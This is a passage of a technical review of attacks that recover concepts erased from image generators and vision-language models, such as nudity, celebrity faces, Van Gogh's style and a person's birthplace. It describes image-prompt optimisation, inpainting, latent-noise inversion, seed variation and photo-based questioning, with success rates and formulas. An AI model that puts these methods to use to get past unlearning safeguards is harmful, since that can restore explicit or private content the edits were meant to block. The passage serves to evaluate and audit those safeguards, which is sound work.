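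The results behind these averages also differ widely between unlearning methods. Against AdvUnlearn, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered churches in 4% of attempts and parachutes in 14%, while RECALL recovered them in 62% and 94%. Against Receler, RECALL recovered churches in 20% of attempts and parachutes in 94%. Against RECE, RECALL recovered churches slightly less often than UnlearnDiffAtk (46% versus 52%).

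RECALL also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 after UCE, where it recovered churches in 92% and 94% of attempts. Both models are closely related to version 1.4, so the results provide little evidence about Flux.

### How much of the concept comes in with the picture?

RECALL starts from a blend of random noise and some of the reference image, and its search mixes in more of the reference at intervals. The loss is exactly zero when the two latents are identical, so copying the reference would minimize it. A church in the final image might therefore get much of its shape from the reference photograph.

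The picture-only control partly addresses this objection. When given the reference image without text, none of the ten models produced a recognisable Van Gogh, and the average for churches was only 15.2%. An unoptimised reference image alone usually wasn't enough to bring these concepts back.

Given only the reference image, with no text or optimisation, the models produced parachutes in 83.2% of outputs. Adding a prompt that asked for a parachute lowered the rate for seven of the ten unlearning methods, from 88% to 32% for Receler. Presumably the edits steered the models away from the word while the image steered them towards the object. RECALL's 97.0% is only about 14 percentage points above the rate for the image alone, so it is weak evidence that the models remembered parachutes.

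Adding a random picture to the text prompt lowered the success rate for all four concepts, perhaps because it gave the denoiser a poor starting point. The control that combines the text with the plain reference picture is therefore better compared with text plus a random picture than with text alone. Compared this way, the reference raised the success rate by 17 percentage points for nudity, 11 for Van Gogh, 21 for churches and 54 for parachutes, and by about 30 on a further set of nudity prompts. The plain reference therefore helped in every task, even where the success rate stayed below the text-only rate, as it did for Van Gogh.

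These controls can't show how much of the concept the optimised picture carries, because none of them tests that picture without a prompt or on a model that never learned the concept. The comparison is also uneven because RECALL keeps searching until the concept appears or its steps run out, whereas the controls only feed in the prompt and picture. The stopping rule also requires something to recognise the concept, which seems inconsistent with the paper's claim that the method needs no external classifier.

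Several of the paper's other experiments suggest that the content of the reference matters a great deal:

- In the nudity test, success fell to nearly the text-only level when the reference showed a bird or a clothed person. Disturbing the model's input was not enough, since the picture had to show something close to the concept.
- Success rose with the share of the reference in the starting blend before levelling off. Beyond a certain share, the images matched the prompt less well.
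- When the search stopped mixing in more of the reference, the success rate fell by up to 40%.

All of this is consistent with the image supplying part of the concept, but also with the image only directing the model to something it already knows, since a photograph of a bird would not help in either case.

Liu and colleagues argue that RECALL recovers the model's own range of images for the concept, not copies of the reference, because RECALL's images were more varied than those from the reference alone. They also tried three other photographs of churches. Across all four references, the success rate was 92–96% for ESD and 66–72% for UCE. This makes close copying of one picture unlikely. But the 50 prompts already describe different scenes, so the results would vary even if the picture supplied a rough church and the text determined everything else. In an earlier version of the paper, they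 warned that backgrounds in the reference could carry over and make the images less diverse.

AdvUnlearn's results for churches are more informative than the averages. The reference photograph produced a church in 8% of images on its own and in 4% with a text prompt, but the optimised image with the same prompt succeeded in 62% of attempts. The unmodified photograph and the prompt cannot explain that increase. Some of it must come from the optimisation, the extra attempts, or knowledge of churches still in the denoiser, and the experiment cannot separate these.

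The distinction may not matter much to someone running a public service, because a user who can upload pictures might get the forbidden content either way. But RECALL requires access to the model's weights, so the relevant figure for a hosted service is closer to the result of the plain-picture control, which requires no optimisation.

### Half-hidden and half-finished pictures

Other tests give the unlearned model part of a picture to finish. Lu and colleagues ran such tests on seven unlearning methods and the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three painting styles. In the inpainting test, they masked part of an image of the concept and had the model fill in the missing area.

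In a second test, the unedited model ran the first 5 or 10 of the 50 steps for generating an image of the concept, and the unlearned model completed the rest. After 5 steps the image is still mostly noise, but it can contain some of the layout. The table gives recognition rates in percent, except for the column of CLIP scores for the filled-in area.

| Model | Plain prompt | Inpainting, whole image | Inpainting, CLIP score inside the mask | Taking over after 5 steps | Taking over after 10 steps |
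|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 77.7 | 29.5 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 69.1 | 26.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 69.1 | 26.8 | 37.8 | 54.8 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 68.5 | 23.9 | 32.5 | 36.9 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 68.2 | 26.3 | 36.5 | 45.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 63.8 | 22.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 66.8 | 25.9 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 61.7 | 24.8 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

The high inpainting rates are weak evidence that a concept has returned, because the classifier judged the whole image, including the part that the tester had supplied. Even STEREO scored 63.8%, although Lu and colleagues describe its fillings as having little or no meaningful content. If the classifier can recognize a church from the visible half, what the model puts in the other half doesn't affect the result.

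The CLIP scores avoid this problem by covering only the masked area, but they are hard to interpret. Gradient ascent scored higher than ESD-u, even though its fillings were supposedly among the least meaningful. It is also unclear what score would show that the concept was absent, since a patch of plain sky beside a church may still match the word "church" to some degree. The sample images give clearer evidence for the task-vector model, which had resisted learned word vectors but filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

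The half-finished pictures are better evidence because every unlearned model started from the same kind of input. When continuing from pictures left after 5 steps, UCE produced a recognisable concept in 42.7% of images, compared with 1.1% for gradient ascent. The early steps alone therefore can't account for UCE's result, and its denoiser must have contributed much of what made the object recognisable.

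General damage to the gradient-ascent model explains only a little of this gap. The classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 52.2% of that model's images, compared with 75.0% for UCE. However, gradient ascent trains directly against the concept, so the model may avoid generating a church even when its input partly shows one. A model that had never learned about churches might score higher than 1.1%.

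The concept also returns more often when the original model draws more of the first steps. For STEREO, the rate rose from 3.2% with 5 steps to 21.2% with 10. RECE shows that resistance to text is a poor predictor of resistance to pictures. The text attack UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against RECE in only 7.2% of cases, but RECE completed the concept in 36.5% of images after 5 steps and 45.4% after 10. The test is mainly useful for audits, because the tester needs the original model to draw the first steps.

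### Starting a video from a picture

Some video generators also accept an image as input, using it as the first frame. *EraseAnything++* extends unlearning from text-to-image to text-to-video models, where it also has to keep the frames consistent and stop errors from spreading through the clip. Success with text prompts would not show that the edit also holds when the clip starts from a picture.

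Testing that would require a carefully chosen first frame. If the frame already shows a church, a church in the rest of the clip is weak evidence that the model can still generate one, because it only has to preserve what the user supplied. A more informative test would start with an empty street and a prompt that moves the camera round the corner to a church. An unlearned movement, such as a dance, would make an even clearer test, because a photograph of someone standing still doesn't contain it. If the model animated that photograph into the dance, the movement would have to come from its weights or the prompt.

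## Can the concept return from the starting noise, without any text?

Unlearning cannot edit the starting noise, so researchers test whether that noise alone can bring a concept back. They use latent inversion to calculate a starting noise that should reproduce a picture of the forgotten concept, then run the unlearned model from that noise with an empty prompt.

### Running generation backwards

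The calculation needs a sampling method that adds no new randomness after the start. The usual choice is DDIM, short for Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models. At each step, the program uses the denoiser's noise guess to estimate the finished latent:

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the current latent, $c$ is the encoded prompt, and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the balance between picture and noise, as in image-to-image generation. The program then mixes the estimate with a smaller amount of the same guessed noise:

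$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$$

Nothing in these formulas is random, so the same starting noise, prompt and weights always produce the same picture. Rearranging them gives the step in the opposite direction, from a cleaner latent to a noisier one:

$$z_t=a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$$

where $a_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$ and $b_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}-a_t\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$.

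The unknown latent $z_t$ appears on both sides of the equation, because the denoiser takes it as input to predict the noise. DDIM inversion avoids this problem by using the prediction for the latent it already has, $\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},c,t-1)$. Neighbouring latents are similar, so the two predictions should be close.

They are not identical, though. Suppose one unrealistically large step takes $\bar\alpha$ from 0.64 to 0.36, which gives $a_t=0.75$ and $b_t=0.35$. If the substitute guess is off by 0.1 somewhere in the latent, the new latent is off by 0.035 there. The next step starts from this slightly wrong latent, which also distorts the next guess, so errors can build up over 50 steps.

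According to *TINA+*, a prompt that describes the picture helps keep the guesses accurate, and without one the errors grow quickly. In the paper's sample images, inversion with an empty prompt lost details of the target even in the unedited model. Putting the concept's name back into the prompt doesn't solve this, because the unlearned model then steers away from the concept.

### Prompts, learned embeddings and inverted noise compared

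Weng and colleagues used ESD, UCE and Receler to erase the ten CIFAR-10 classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested several kinds of input on the same unlearned models. They generated 150 reference pictures per class with the unedited model, using five short prompts and 30 random seeds per prompt. A seed is a number that determines the starting noise.

The team learned embeddings from the reference pictures and inverted the pictures to starting noises, using the unlearned model in the white-box tests and the original model in the black-box tests. The adversarial prompts came from Ring-A-Bell. The team used an empty prompt with the inverted noises. The table shows concept reproduction rates in percent.

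| Input | Unedited | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 96.1 | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 95.0 | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding, white-box | – | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Learned embedding, black-box | – | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embedding, black-box, noisy references | – | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |
| Inverted noise, white-box | – | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
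| Inverted noise, black-box | – | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

Receler's adversarial training protected it completely against adversarial prompts, but its protection against learned embeddings was partial and varied by class. With a white-box embedding, dogs returned in 92.0% of images, up from 2.0% with plain prompts, while birds returned in only 18.0%. The training made no difference against inverted noise. One passage in the paper attributes rates above 90% only to methods without adversarial training, but the paper's results show 94.4% for Receler.

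In the black-box test with learned embeddings, adding slight random noise to the reference pictures raised ESD's rate from 41.2% to 74.0%. Weng and colleagues suggest that the noise shifts the embedding's meaning, which would move it away from the inputs that the edit suppresses. The noise hardly helped against Receler.

The white-box inversion rates are close to the highest possible, since the detector found the object in 96.1% of the reference pictures, which came from the unedited model. Nearly every object was therefore still detectable after its picture was inverted to noise and regenerated. But the inversion tests covered only the three unlearned models. Without a rate for the unedited model, or for one that never learned the class, the tests cannot show whether the unlearned models remember airplanes or can rebuild pictures in general.

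In the black-box tests on UCE, starting noises calculated on the original model worked as well as those calculated on the unlearned one, and no class differed by more than 1.4 percentage points. With an empty prompt, the two models evidently behave almost identically, as one would expect when an edit is fitted to particular text vectors.

ESD had a larger effect on the model's behaviour without text. Starting noises fitted to the original model restored the airplane in only 57.3% of images, while noises fitted to ESD's own weights restored it in 92.9%. So ESD's edit changed which starting noises lead to an airplane, but such noises still exist.

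### Why adding a prompt lowers the rate

Weng and colleagues repeated the inversion tests with three other prompts: "image", "object" and the name of the erased class. The table gives the white-box rates in percent.

| Prompt | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| "image" | 70.7 | 74.7 | 77.3 |
| "object" | 55.7 | 47.9 | 56.9 |
| Name of the class | 57.5 | 91.2 | 59.7 |

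With ESD and Receler, the erased name lowered the rate, but "object" lowered it even further, so the drop alone doesn't show that the name triggers suppression. With UCE, "object" nearly halved the rate, while the erased name hardly affected it.

Guidance probably explains much of this. The published inversion formula uses a single noise guess, whereas generation combined two guesses with a guidance scale of 7.5. With an empty prompt, the two guesses are the same, so guidance has no effect and generation can retrace the inversion. With any other prompt, guidance amplifies the difference between the guesses. Inversion didn't include this change, so the picture drifts from the original. If UCE has made "airplane" act much like an empty prompt, the difference is small and the airplane still appears. The lower rates therefore reflect poorer reconstruction as well as any suppression of the concept.

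Another test inverted the pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and regenerated them with the unlearned versions of 1.4. The object returned in 89.9% of images for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler. UCE's rate is 17 percentage points lower than in the ordinary black-box test, although the paper states that the rates are consistently higher. At least for ESD and Receler, a tester did not need the exact model that the unlearned one was made from.

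### Correcting the inversion at every step

TINA+ replaces the substitute guess with a search. At each step, it begins with the latent from DDIM inversion and adjusts it to satisfy the exact equation under an empty prompt, written $\varnothing$:

$$L_{\mathrm{fp}}(z_t)=\lVert a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)-z_t\rVert_2^2$$

A latent where this loss is zero is called a fixed point, because putting it into the right-hand side of the equation returns the same latent. The search changes only the latent, not the unlearned model's weights. The same model then generates a picture from the resulting noise, again with an empty prompt.

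*TINA+* covers twelve unlearning methods and four tasks: nudity, Van Gogh's style, objects and celebrity faces. It tests each method only on suitable tasks, so each average below covers eight methods, and the eight differ between tasks. The target pictures came from unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. UnlearnDiffAtk had the highest average success rate of the text attacks on every task. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

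| Concept | UnlearnDiffAtk, average | TINA+, average | UnlearnDiffAtk on STEREO | TINA+ on STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 57.5 | 91.7 | 25.4 | 97.5 |
| Van Gogh | 46.9 | 66.8 | 0.0 | 46.0 |
| Church | 49.8 | 89.5 | 10.0 | 78.0 |
| Garbage truck | 39.3 | 79.3 | 6.0 | 66.0 |
| Parachute | 56.8 | 88.5 | 6.0 | 80.0 |
| Tench | 32.3 | 75.0 | 2.0 | 66.0 |

The gap between text attacks and TINA+ is widest for methods designed to resist text attacks, such as STEREO. For three celebrities, all five text attacks scored 0% against STEREO, while TINA+ recovered Taylor Swift in 94% of attempts, Elon Musk in 46% and Adam Lambert in 64%. TINA+ also did better than Concept Inversion's learned word vectors in all six comparisons.

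Text search sometimes worked better than inversion on more weakly edited models. After Forget-Me-Not, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered churches in 98% of attempts, compared with 92% for TINA+. It also did slightly better than TINA+ for Swift and Musk after ESD. An auditor who used only inversion would underestimate the leakage in these cases.

The results for Van Gogh suggest that TINA+ reconstructs style less reliably than objects. Even after unlearning with SPM, TINA+ brought back his style in only 74% of attempts, compared with 88% for UnlearnDiffAtk. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* found in 2024 that pictures with fine texture, such as brushstrokes or brickwork, were harder to reconstruct accurately. The lower average for Van Gogh is therefore weak evidence that unlearning removes styles more thoroughly than objects.

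For churches, TINA+ succeeded in 78% to 94% of attempts across the eight unlearning methods, while UnlearnDiffAtk's rates ranged from 4% to 98%. TINA+'s narrower range could mean that all eight methods left the model's ability to draw churches largely intact, or that TINA+ can rebuild a supplied picture with almost any working denoiser. The paper gives no success rate for the unedited model, which would have shown how much each method lowered the rate.

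The method also worked on PixArt, a generator that uses a transformer instead of the U-shaped network in Stable Diffusion. After the researchers used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, none of 50 ordinary generations showed a parachute, but TINA+ brought one back in 42 of 50 attempts. This test covered only one concept and one unlearning method.

The researchers also took the starting noises for four kinds of object and examined the activations they produced in ESD's denoiser. The noises did not form clear groups, but the activations separated by object. This could mean that the denoiser retains knowledge of the concepts, or only that it responds differently to the four kinds of picture because their shapes and colours differ.

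### A network that has learned nothing

The most revealing experiment in *TINA+* is its negative control, which replaced the denoiser with one whose weights were random. This denoiser had never been trained on pictures, so every recognisable result was a false positive. The experiment ran four versions of the inversion on 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of Taylor Swift, then checked the results with the same classifiers as before. The table gives false-positive rates in percent.

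| Inversion | Van Gogh | Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 48 | 86 |
| With the fixed-point search | 60 | 88 |
| With the search and a later starting step | 28 | 60 |
| TINA+, which adds an energy constraint | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary DDIM inversion made a network with no knowledge of Taylor Swift produce recognisable pictures of her in 86% of attempts. An extreme case helps to explain how. Suppose the denoiser always guesses zero noise. Each inversion step then only multiplies the latent by $a_t$, and after the last step $T$,

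$$z_T=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\;z_0$$

If $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}=0.1$, the supposed starting noise is the original picture's latent multiplied by 0.1. Generation reverses the multiplication and returns the picture without any contribution from the denoiser.

A random network doesn't predict exactly zero, but it can fail in a similar way. The fixed-point search worsens the problem because its equation holds for any denoiser, trained or not. Solving that equation more accurately improves the round trip, which fits the rise in false positives from 48% to 60% for Van Gogh. TINA, the method's first version, used only this search, so it could not reliably distinguish a concept the model had retained from a copied picture.

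The same doubt applies to the inversion rates Weng and colleagues reported, since they used DDIM inversion with an empty prompt. But their denoisers were trained networks, and inversion on unedited Stable Diffusion followed a much more normal path than on the random network. The control shows that a high reconstruction rate isn't enough to rule out false positives, but it doesn't show that their results were false positives.

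### The energy constraint

TINA+ detects hidden copies by checking the size of the latent at each step. It defines the latent's energy as the sum of its squared values, $\lVert z_t\rVert_2^2$. When noise replaces a picture in the normal way, the expected energy is

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert_2^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

where $D$ is the number of values in the latent, 16,384 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each value of standard Gaussian noise has an expected square of 1, so pure noise should have an energy of about $D$. In practice, the original picture's latent has less than that, and the energy should rise as noise replaces it. In the zero-guess example, it falls instead to $\bar\alpha_T\lVert z_0\rVert_2^2$. Measurements on the random network showed the same kind of collapse, with the energy moving in the wrong direction.

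Some variation around $m_t$ is normal, so the method divides the difference by the standard deviation of the energy:

$$r_t=\frac{\lVert z_t\rVert_2^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}},\qquad v_t=2(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2D+4\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\lVert z_0\rVert_2^2$$

The search then minimises $L_{\mathrm{fp}}$ plus a penalty:

$$L_{\mathrm{eng}}=\max(0,\,-r_t-10)^2$$

This penalty is zero unless the energy is more than ten standard deviations below its expected value. For almost pure noise, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2\times16{,}384}\approx181$, so the penalty begins when the energy drops below roughly 14,600. A nearly empty latent would be about 90 standard deviations below the expected value.

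TINA+ also skips the first tenth of the inversion, because the normal variation in energy at very low noise levels is so small that tiny numerical errors look large by comparison. Instead, it adds the matching amount of random noise to the target in one step and starts inverting from there. In the control, this later start reduced false positives only to 28% and 60%. The energy constraint reduced both to zero.

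The random network's pictures themselves changed, not only how the classifier labelled them. On DreamSim, a measure of visual difference that matches human judgements, the average distance from the Taylor Swift targets rose from 0.140 with the fixed-point search alone to 0.625 with TINA+, and the distance for Van Gogh rose from 0.181 to 0.493. Building the constraint into the search matters because a check applied afterwards could reject the faulty path but would still leave the tester with a convincing picture.

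The control makes the TINA+ results much more credible than those from unconstrained inversion, but it is a limited check. It covers only two concepts, and zero false positives in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The penalty measures only the latent's overall energy, so a latent with normal energy could still contain a faint outline of the target. A random network is also the easiest negative control to pass, because it cannot remove noise from any picture.

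### How unusual the inverted noises are

An inverted noise would matter more to ordinary users if it resembled the noise the program draws for them. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* examined whether it does in 2024, with nine unlearning methods and six concepts, including churches, tench and Van Gogh's style. It used a more accurate inversion method than DDIM and kept each picture's caption as the prompt, so the test still used text.

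For each concept, the paper measured how far the likelihoods of its inverted noises were from those of true random noise, then divided that distance by the corresponding distance for ordinary photographs. A ratio of 1 means that the forgotten concept's noises were no more unusual than the photographs'. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, and many of the others were close to the unedited model's. In the paper's example of successful forgetting, the ratio is 43.

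Many starting noises can also produce the same picture. The researchers began the search from ten unrelated photographs and found ten well-separated noises that each led an ESD model to generate roughly the same tench. Retraining the model to respond differently to one of these noises would not stop the others from producing the tench.

The same paper gives an early reason for caution about inversion. The researchers cut a picture of a church into patches, shuffled them, inverted the scrambled picture and regenerated it with a model that had unlearned churches. After they put the patches back in order, the result still had a fairly high CLIP similarity to the word "church", though a classifier no longer recognised a church in it. Hardly anyone would say the model remembers that scrambled picture, so some of the reconstruction must come from a general ability to reproduce pictures.

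The jumble did stand out by likelihood. Random noise of this size has an average negative log-likelihood of about 23,200, with a standard deviation of about 90, and higher values mean less likely noise. The intact church's noise scored 23,050, roughly two standard deviations from the average, while the shuffled one's scored 23,890, about seven away. However, TINA+'s constraint would not have excluded the jumble, because it penalises only energy that is too low and the jumble's noise had too much.

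Even if a starting noise that produces the concept has an ordinary likelihood, users might rarely see the concept, because almost all random noise has nearly the same likelihood, including noise that leads to pictures of something else. Measuring how often the concept appears requires drawing noises at random and checking the resulting images.

### Leakage from ordinary random seeds

In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) varied the starting noise but kept the text prompts. They took 200 prompts from the nudity section of a standard benchmark and generated one image per prompt with the benchmark's fixed seed, then 20 more per prompt with other seeds (4,000 images per model). They did not optimise the prompts or the noise. An image counted as a failure if a detector gave it a nudity score above 0.5.

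The last column of the table shows what share of images failed across 20 seeds, counting only prompts that passed with the fixed seed. EAP is a fine-tuning method, and SalUn updates only the weights that most influence the concept.

| Model | Failures, fixed seed (%) | Failures in 4,000 images | Failures, 20 seeds (%) | Failures after passing the fixed seed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.5 | 3,408 | 85.2 | 70 |
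| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0 | 3,245 | 81.1 | 55 |
| UCE | 35.5 | 1,339 | 33.5 | 25 |
| MACE | 30.5 | 1,235 | 30.9 | 22 |
| EAP | 32.5 | 1,142 | 28.6 | 25 |
| Receler | 19.5 | 693 | 17.3 | 12 |
| ESD | 14.0 | 510 | 12.8 | 7 |
| ACE | 14.0 | 491 | 12.3 | 4 |
| SalUn | 2.0 | 88 | 2.2 | 1 |

The paper summarises these results as nearly 1,000 failures in 4,000 images. That figure is reasonable for a typical method, since the eight methods have a mean of 1,093 failures and a median of 918, but it doesn't show that they range from 88 to 3,245.

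Komaei Koma and colleagues call the effect "probabilistic forgetting" and warn that fixed-seed tests create an illusion of safety. Their figures support a narrower warning, that testing a prompt with one seed does not show that the prompt is safe. One seed per prompt did give a fair estimate of the average failure rate. For most methods, that rate was about the same with one seed as with twenty, and for ESD it was slightly lower with twenty.

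For ESD, 172 prompts passed the fixed-seed test, but 7% of their later images failed, accounting for about 240 of the 510 failures. The other 270 or so came from the 28 prompts that had already failed the test, which failed again with roughly half of the new seeds. Leakage was concentrated in those 28 prompts, but passing once did not make a prompt reliable. A prompt that fails for 7% of seeds would pass a single test 93% of the time and twenty tests in a row 23% of the time.

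Diffusion models normally depend on the seed, even without unlearning. The unedited model produced no nudity for 31 prompts with the fixed seed, but produced it in 70% of the later images from those prompts. Unlearning lowered the probability of nudity by amounts that varied between prompts, and often left it above zero.

The paper attributes the remaining failures to how unlearning samples noise. As a method like ESD removes a concept, fewer of the images the model generates for its own training show it, so more of the updates go to cases that are already safe. Adding many more updates can harm other concepts, so it is not a good solution. In the nudity tests, giving more weight to the noises that still produce the concept reduced failures for all six methods tried, which supports this explanation.

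SalUn and ACE had the two lowest counts. SalUn's 88 failures came with the worst image quality of all the models, and its pictures matched harmless prompts least well, so some of its apparent forgetting may be general damage. ACE kept much better quality, and it trains the model's noise prediction both with and without a prompt. It is therefore an obvious candidate for a text-free test, but the twelve methods in *TINA+* do not include it.

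## If a vision-language model forgets a fact in text, does it forget it in images?

Unlike image generators, vision-language models answer in words, so developers usually want them to forget facts, such as a person's birthplace or profession. A user might ask for these facts by naming the person or by providing a photograph of them.

### How a name and a face lead to the same fact

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, describe the usual design. An image encoder $V$ turns the picture $x_I$ into vectors, a projection layer $P$ converts these into the kind of vectors that the language model uses for words, and the language model $L$ processes both together:

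$$e_I=V(x_I),\qquad e_{IT}=P(e_I),\qquad y=L(e_T,e_{IT})$$

Here $e_T$ is the encoded question and $y$ is the answer. The language model receives a photograph as a series of extra vectors alongside those for the words. Some designs feed the image in through cross-attention instead.

Ines Marten is an invented person who works as a glassblower. A user can ask a vision-language model about her profession by giving it her name, her portrait, or both. If the user gives only her name, the answer depends on what the language model associates with that name. If the user gives only her portrait, the image vectors have to lead to "glassblower", either by way of her name or directly from her face.

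The equations show that changing only $V$ or $P$ leaves the answer to the written question exactly the same, because neither part is used for it. Sarwar and colleagues' general unlearning objective for vision-language models adjusts only the image encoder and the layers that combine image and text, so it can do little to change answers to purely written questions. Changing $L$ could affect every answer, because all of them depend on it. But an edit to $L$ trained only on questions that contain the name may change little except the response to that name, much as other wordings still worked after UCE's edit to "church".

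Forgetting transfers between modalities if unlearning with one kind of input also removes the fact for the other. Let $T$ stand for text alone and $M$ for text with an image. If $A_b$ is the model's original accuracy on questions of type $b$, and $A'_{a\to b}$ its accuracy on them after unlearning with data of type $a$, the relative drop is

$$d_{a\to b}=\frac{A_b-A'_{a\to b}}{A_b}$$

Suppose that before unlearning, a model gives the right profession for 90 of 100 people when given their names and for 80 when shown their portraits. After text-only unlearning, it is right for 27 names and 60 portraits. The relative drops are $d_{T\to T}=70\%$ and $d_{T\to M}=25\%$, so only about a third of the forgetting has carried over to portraits. An auditor who tested only with names would miss how much the model can still recall from portraits.

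The choice of portrait matters too, because if it shows Ines standing at a furnace with a blowpipe, a model that was never trained on anything about her could identify her profession from the image alone.

### Where the model learned the fact

With a public model, nobody knows whether a fact came from text, captioned pictures or both. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100 people. For each one, they generated 100 photographs and 100 written descriptions of the person's appearance for training, plus one more of each for testing. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, to name the people from either the photographs or the descriptions.

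Learning transferred better from photographs to descriptions than the other way round. In runs that also taught the model each person's favourite number, models trained on descriptions named everyone correctly from a new description but only 35–36% of people from a photograph. Models trained on photographs named everyone correctly from a new photograph and 62–68% of people from a description. Larger versions of Gemma were more accurate with both kinds of input, but the relation between the two accuracies hardly changed.

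Wen and colleagues first tried unlearning by gradient ascent, which damaged the models too much. They instead continued training with wrong names and measured how far accuracy on the original names fell. When they retrained a model on the kind of input from which it had learned the names, accuracy fell by similar proportions for photographs and descriptions. But a model taught from photographs and retrained on descriptions lost much of its accuracy on descriptions and very little on photographs. Retraining a description-taught model on photographs likewise reduced accuracy notably less on descriptions than on photographs.

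The original training may create the main association, which the other kind of input then relies on. Overwriting the main association would therefore change answers to both kinds of input, while overwriting the weaker one would leave the main one in place. But the experiment replaces one name with another, so it might not predict what happens when a developer trains a model to give no answer.

### Unlearning real people and places

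Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, tested facts that models had learned in ordinary training. Their benchmark, UNLINK-VL, covers 250 entities, such as people, landmarks, films and companies. It includes an entity only if two families of models recognised it from its name and from its picture, so that entities the models never knew aren't counted as forgotten.

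The facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and each is a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Taylor Swift, place of birth, West Reading). Every test question has one version that names the subject and another that shows a picture and uses a phrase such as "the person in the image" instead. The training material comes in the same two versions, and the picture used in unlearning is never the one used in the test. There are 11,906 direct questions about the 250 targets and 20,351 about 500 related entities that the model should still know.

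The team compared four unlearning methods on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO) both make the correct statements less likely without offering a replacement. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer a false statement to the true one. Refusal training teaches it to give replies like "I don't know". The table shows the percentage of direct questions that the model still answered correctly when the team tuned all its weights.

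| Method | Text-only unlearning, written questions | Text-only unlearning, image questions | Multimodal unlearning, written questions | Multimodal unlearning, image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.1 | 82.6 | 85.1 | 82.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1 | 74.2 | 66.8 | 52.4 |
| DPO | 58.9 | 75.8 | 68.4 | 56.0 |
| NPO | 49.8 | 71.0 | 62.9 | 45.2 |
| Refusal training | 52.9 | 72.6 | 64.3 | 48.8 |

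With NPO, text-only unlearning lowered accuracy by 41.5% of its original value on written questions and 14.0% on image questions, a gap of 27.4 percentage points. Multimodal unlearning lowered accuracy by 45.3% on image questions and 26.1% on written ones, a gap of 19.2 points. Each method was also tested with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Across all eight combinations, the gap averaged 21.2 points after text-only unlearning and 12.2 points after multimodal unlearning.

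The difference is larger when measured as a share of the forgetting achieved with the trained input. Between 19% and 34% of that forgetting carried over from text to images, compared with 58% to 66% from images to text.

Even these figures probably overstate how much text-only unlearning made the models forget on image questions, because some of the drop was general damage. After text-only NPO, accuracy on image questions fell by 11.6 points for the targets and by 11.9 points for the related entities that the model was supposed to keep. With gradient ascent, the related entities lost twice as much as the targets (17.0 points versus 8.4). In four of the eight combinations, the targets fared no worse than the related entities, so those drops are hard to attribute to forgetting the targets. By contrast, multimodal unlearning lowered accuracy on written questions more for the targets than for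 the related entities in all eight combinations, for example by 22.2 points versus 12.5 with NPO.

Liu, Chen and colleagues illustrate the leak with Taylor Swift's birthplace. After text-only NPO, the model replied to the written question that it didn't know the exact location, but answered "West Reading" when shown her picture. After refusal training, it replied that it didn't know in both cases, so the leak does not occur with every unlearning method.

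The asymmetry also appeared in Qwen3-VL-32B, a model four times larger. With LoRA, the gap was 14.0 to 16.2 points from text to images and 6.3 to 10.3 points from images to text.

A likely cause is that every sentence in the written training contains the entity's name, so the model can satisfy the objective by responding differently to that name. The multimodal training sentences refer only to "the person in the picture", and the test pictures are new, so the edit has to weaken either the model's recognition of the person or the fact itself. Weakening the fact also affects written questions, which would explain why multimodal unlearning transfers better but still incompletely. This is an inference from accuracy figures, since the experiments did not trace whether the recognition or the fact had changed.

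The result seems to conflict with the findings from the invented people. A model presumably learns most birthplaces from text, so text-only unlearning ought to work about equally well for both kinds of question. But the two experiments used very different written inputs. Wen and colleagues used descriptions of a person's looks, which a model has to match to an identity much as it does a face, while UNLINK-VL gives the person's name. Forgetting might transfer well between a description and a face, because both require the model to recognise someone, but poorly between a name and a face.

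### Questions that go through another fact

UNLINK-VL also contains 3,398 questions that link two facts. One about Ines Marten might be "Which country is her birthplace in?" To answer it step by step, the model would need to recall her birthplace, which it was supposed to forget, and know which country that town is in, a fact it wasn't supposed to forget.

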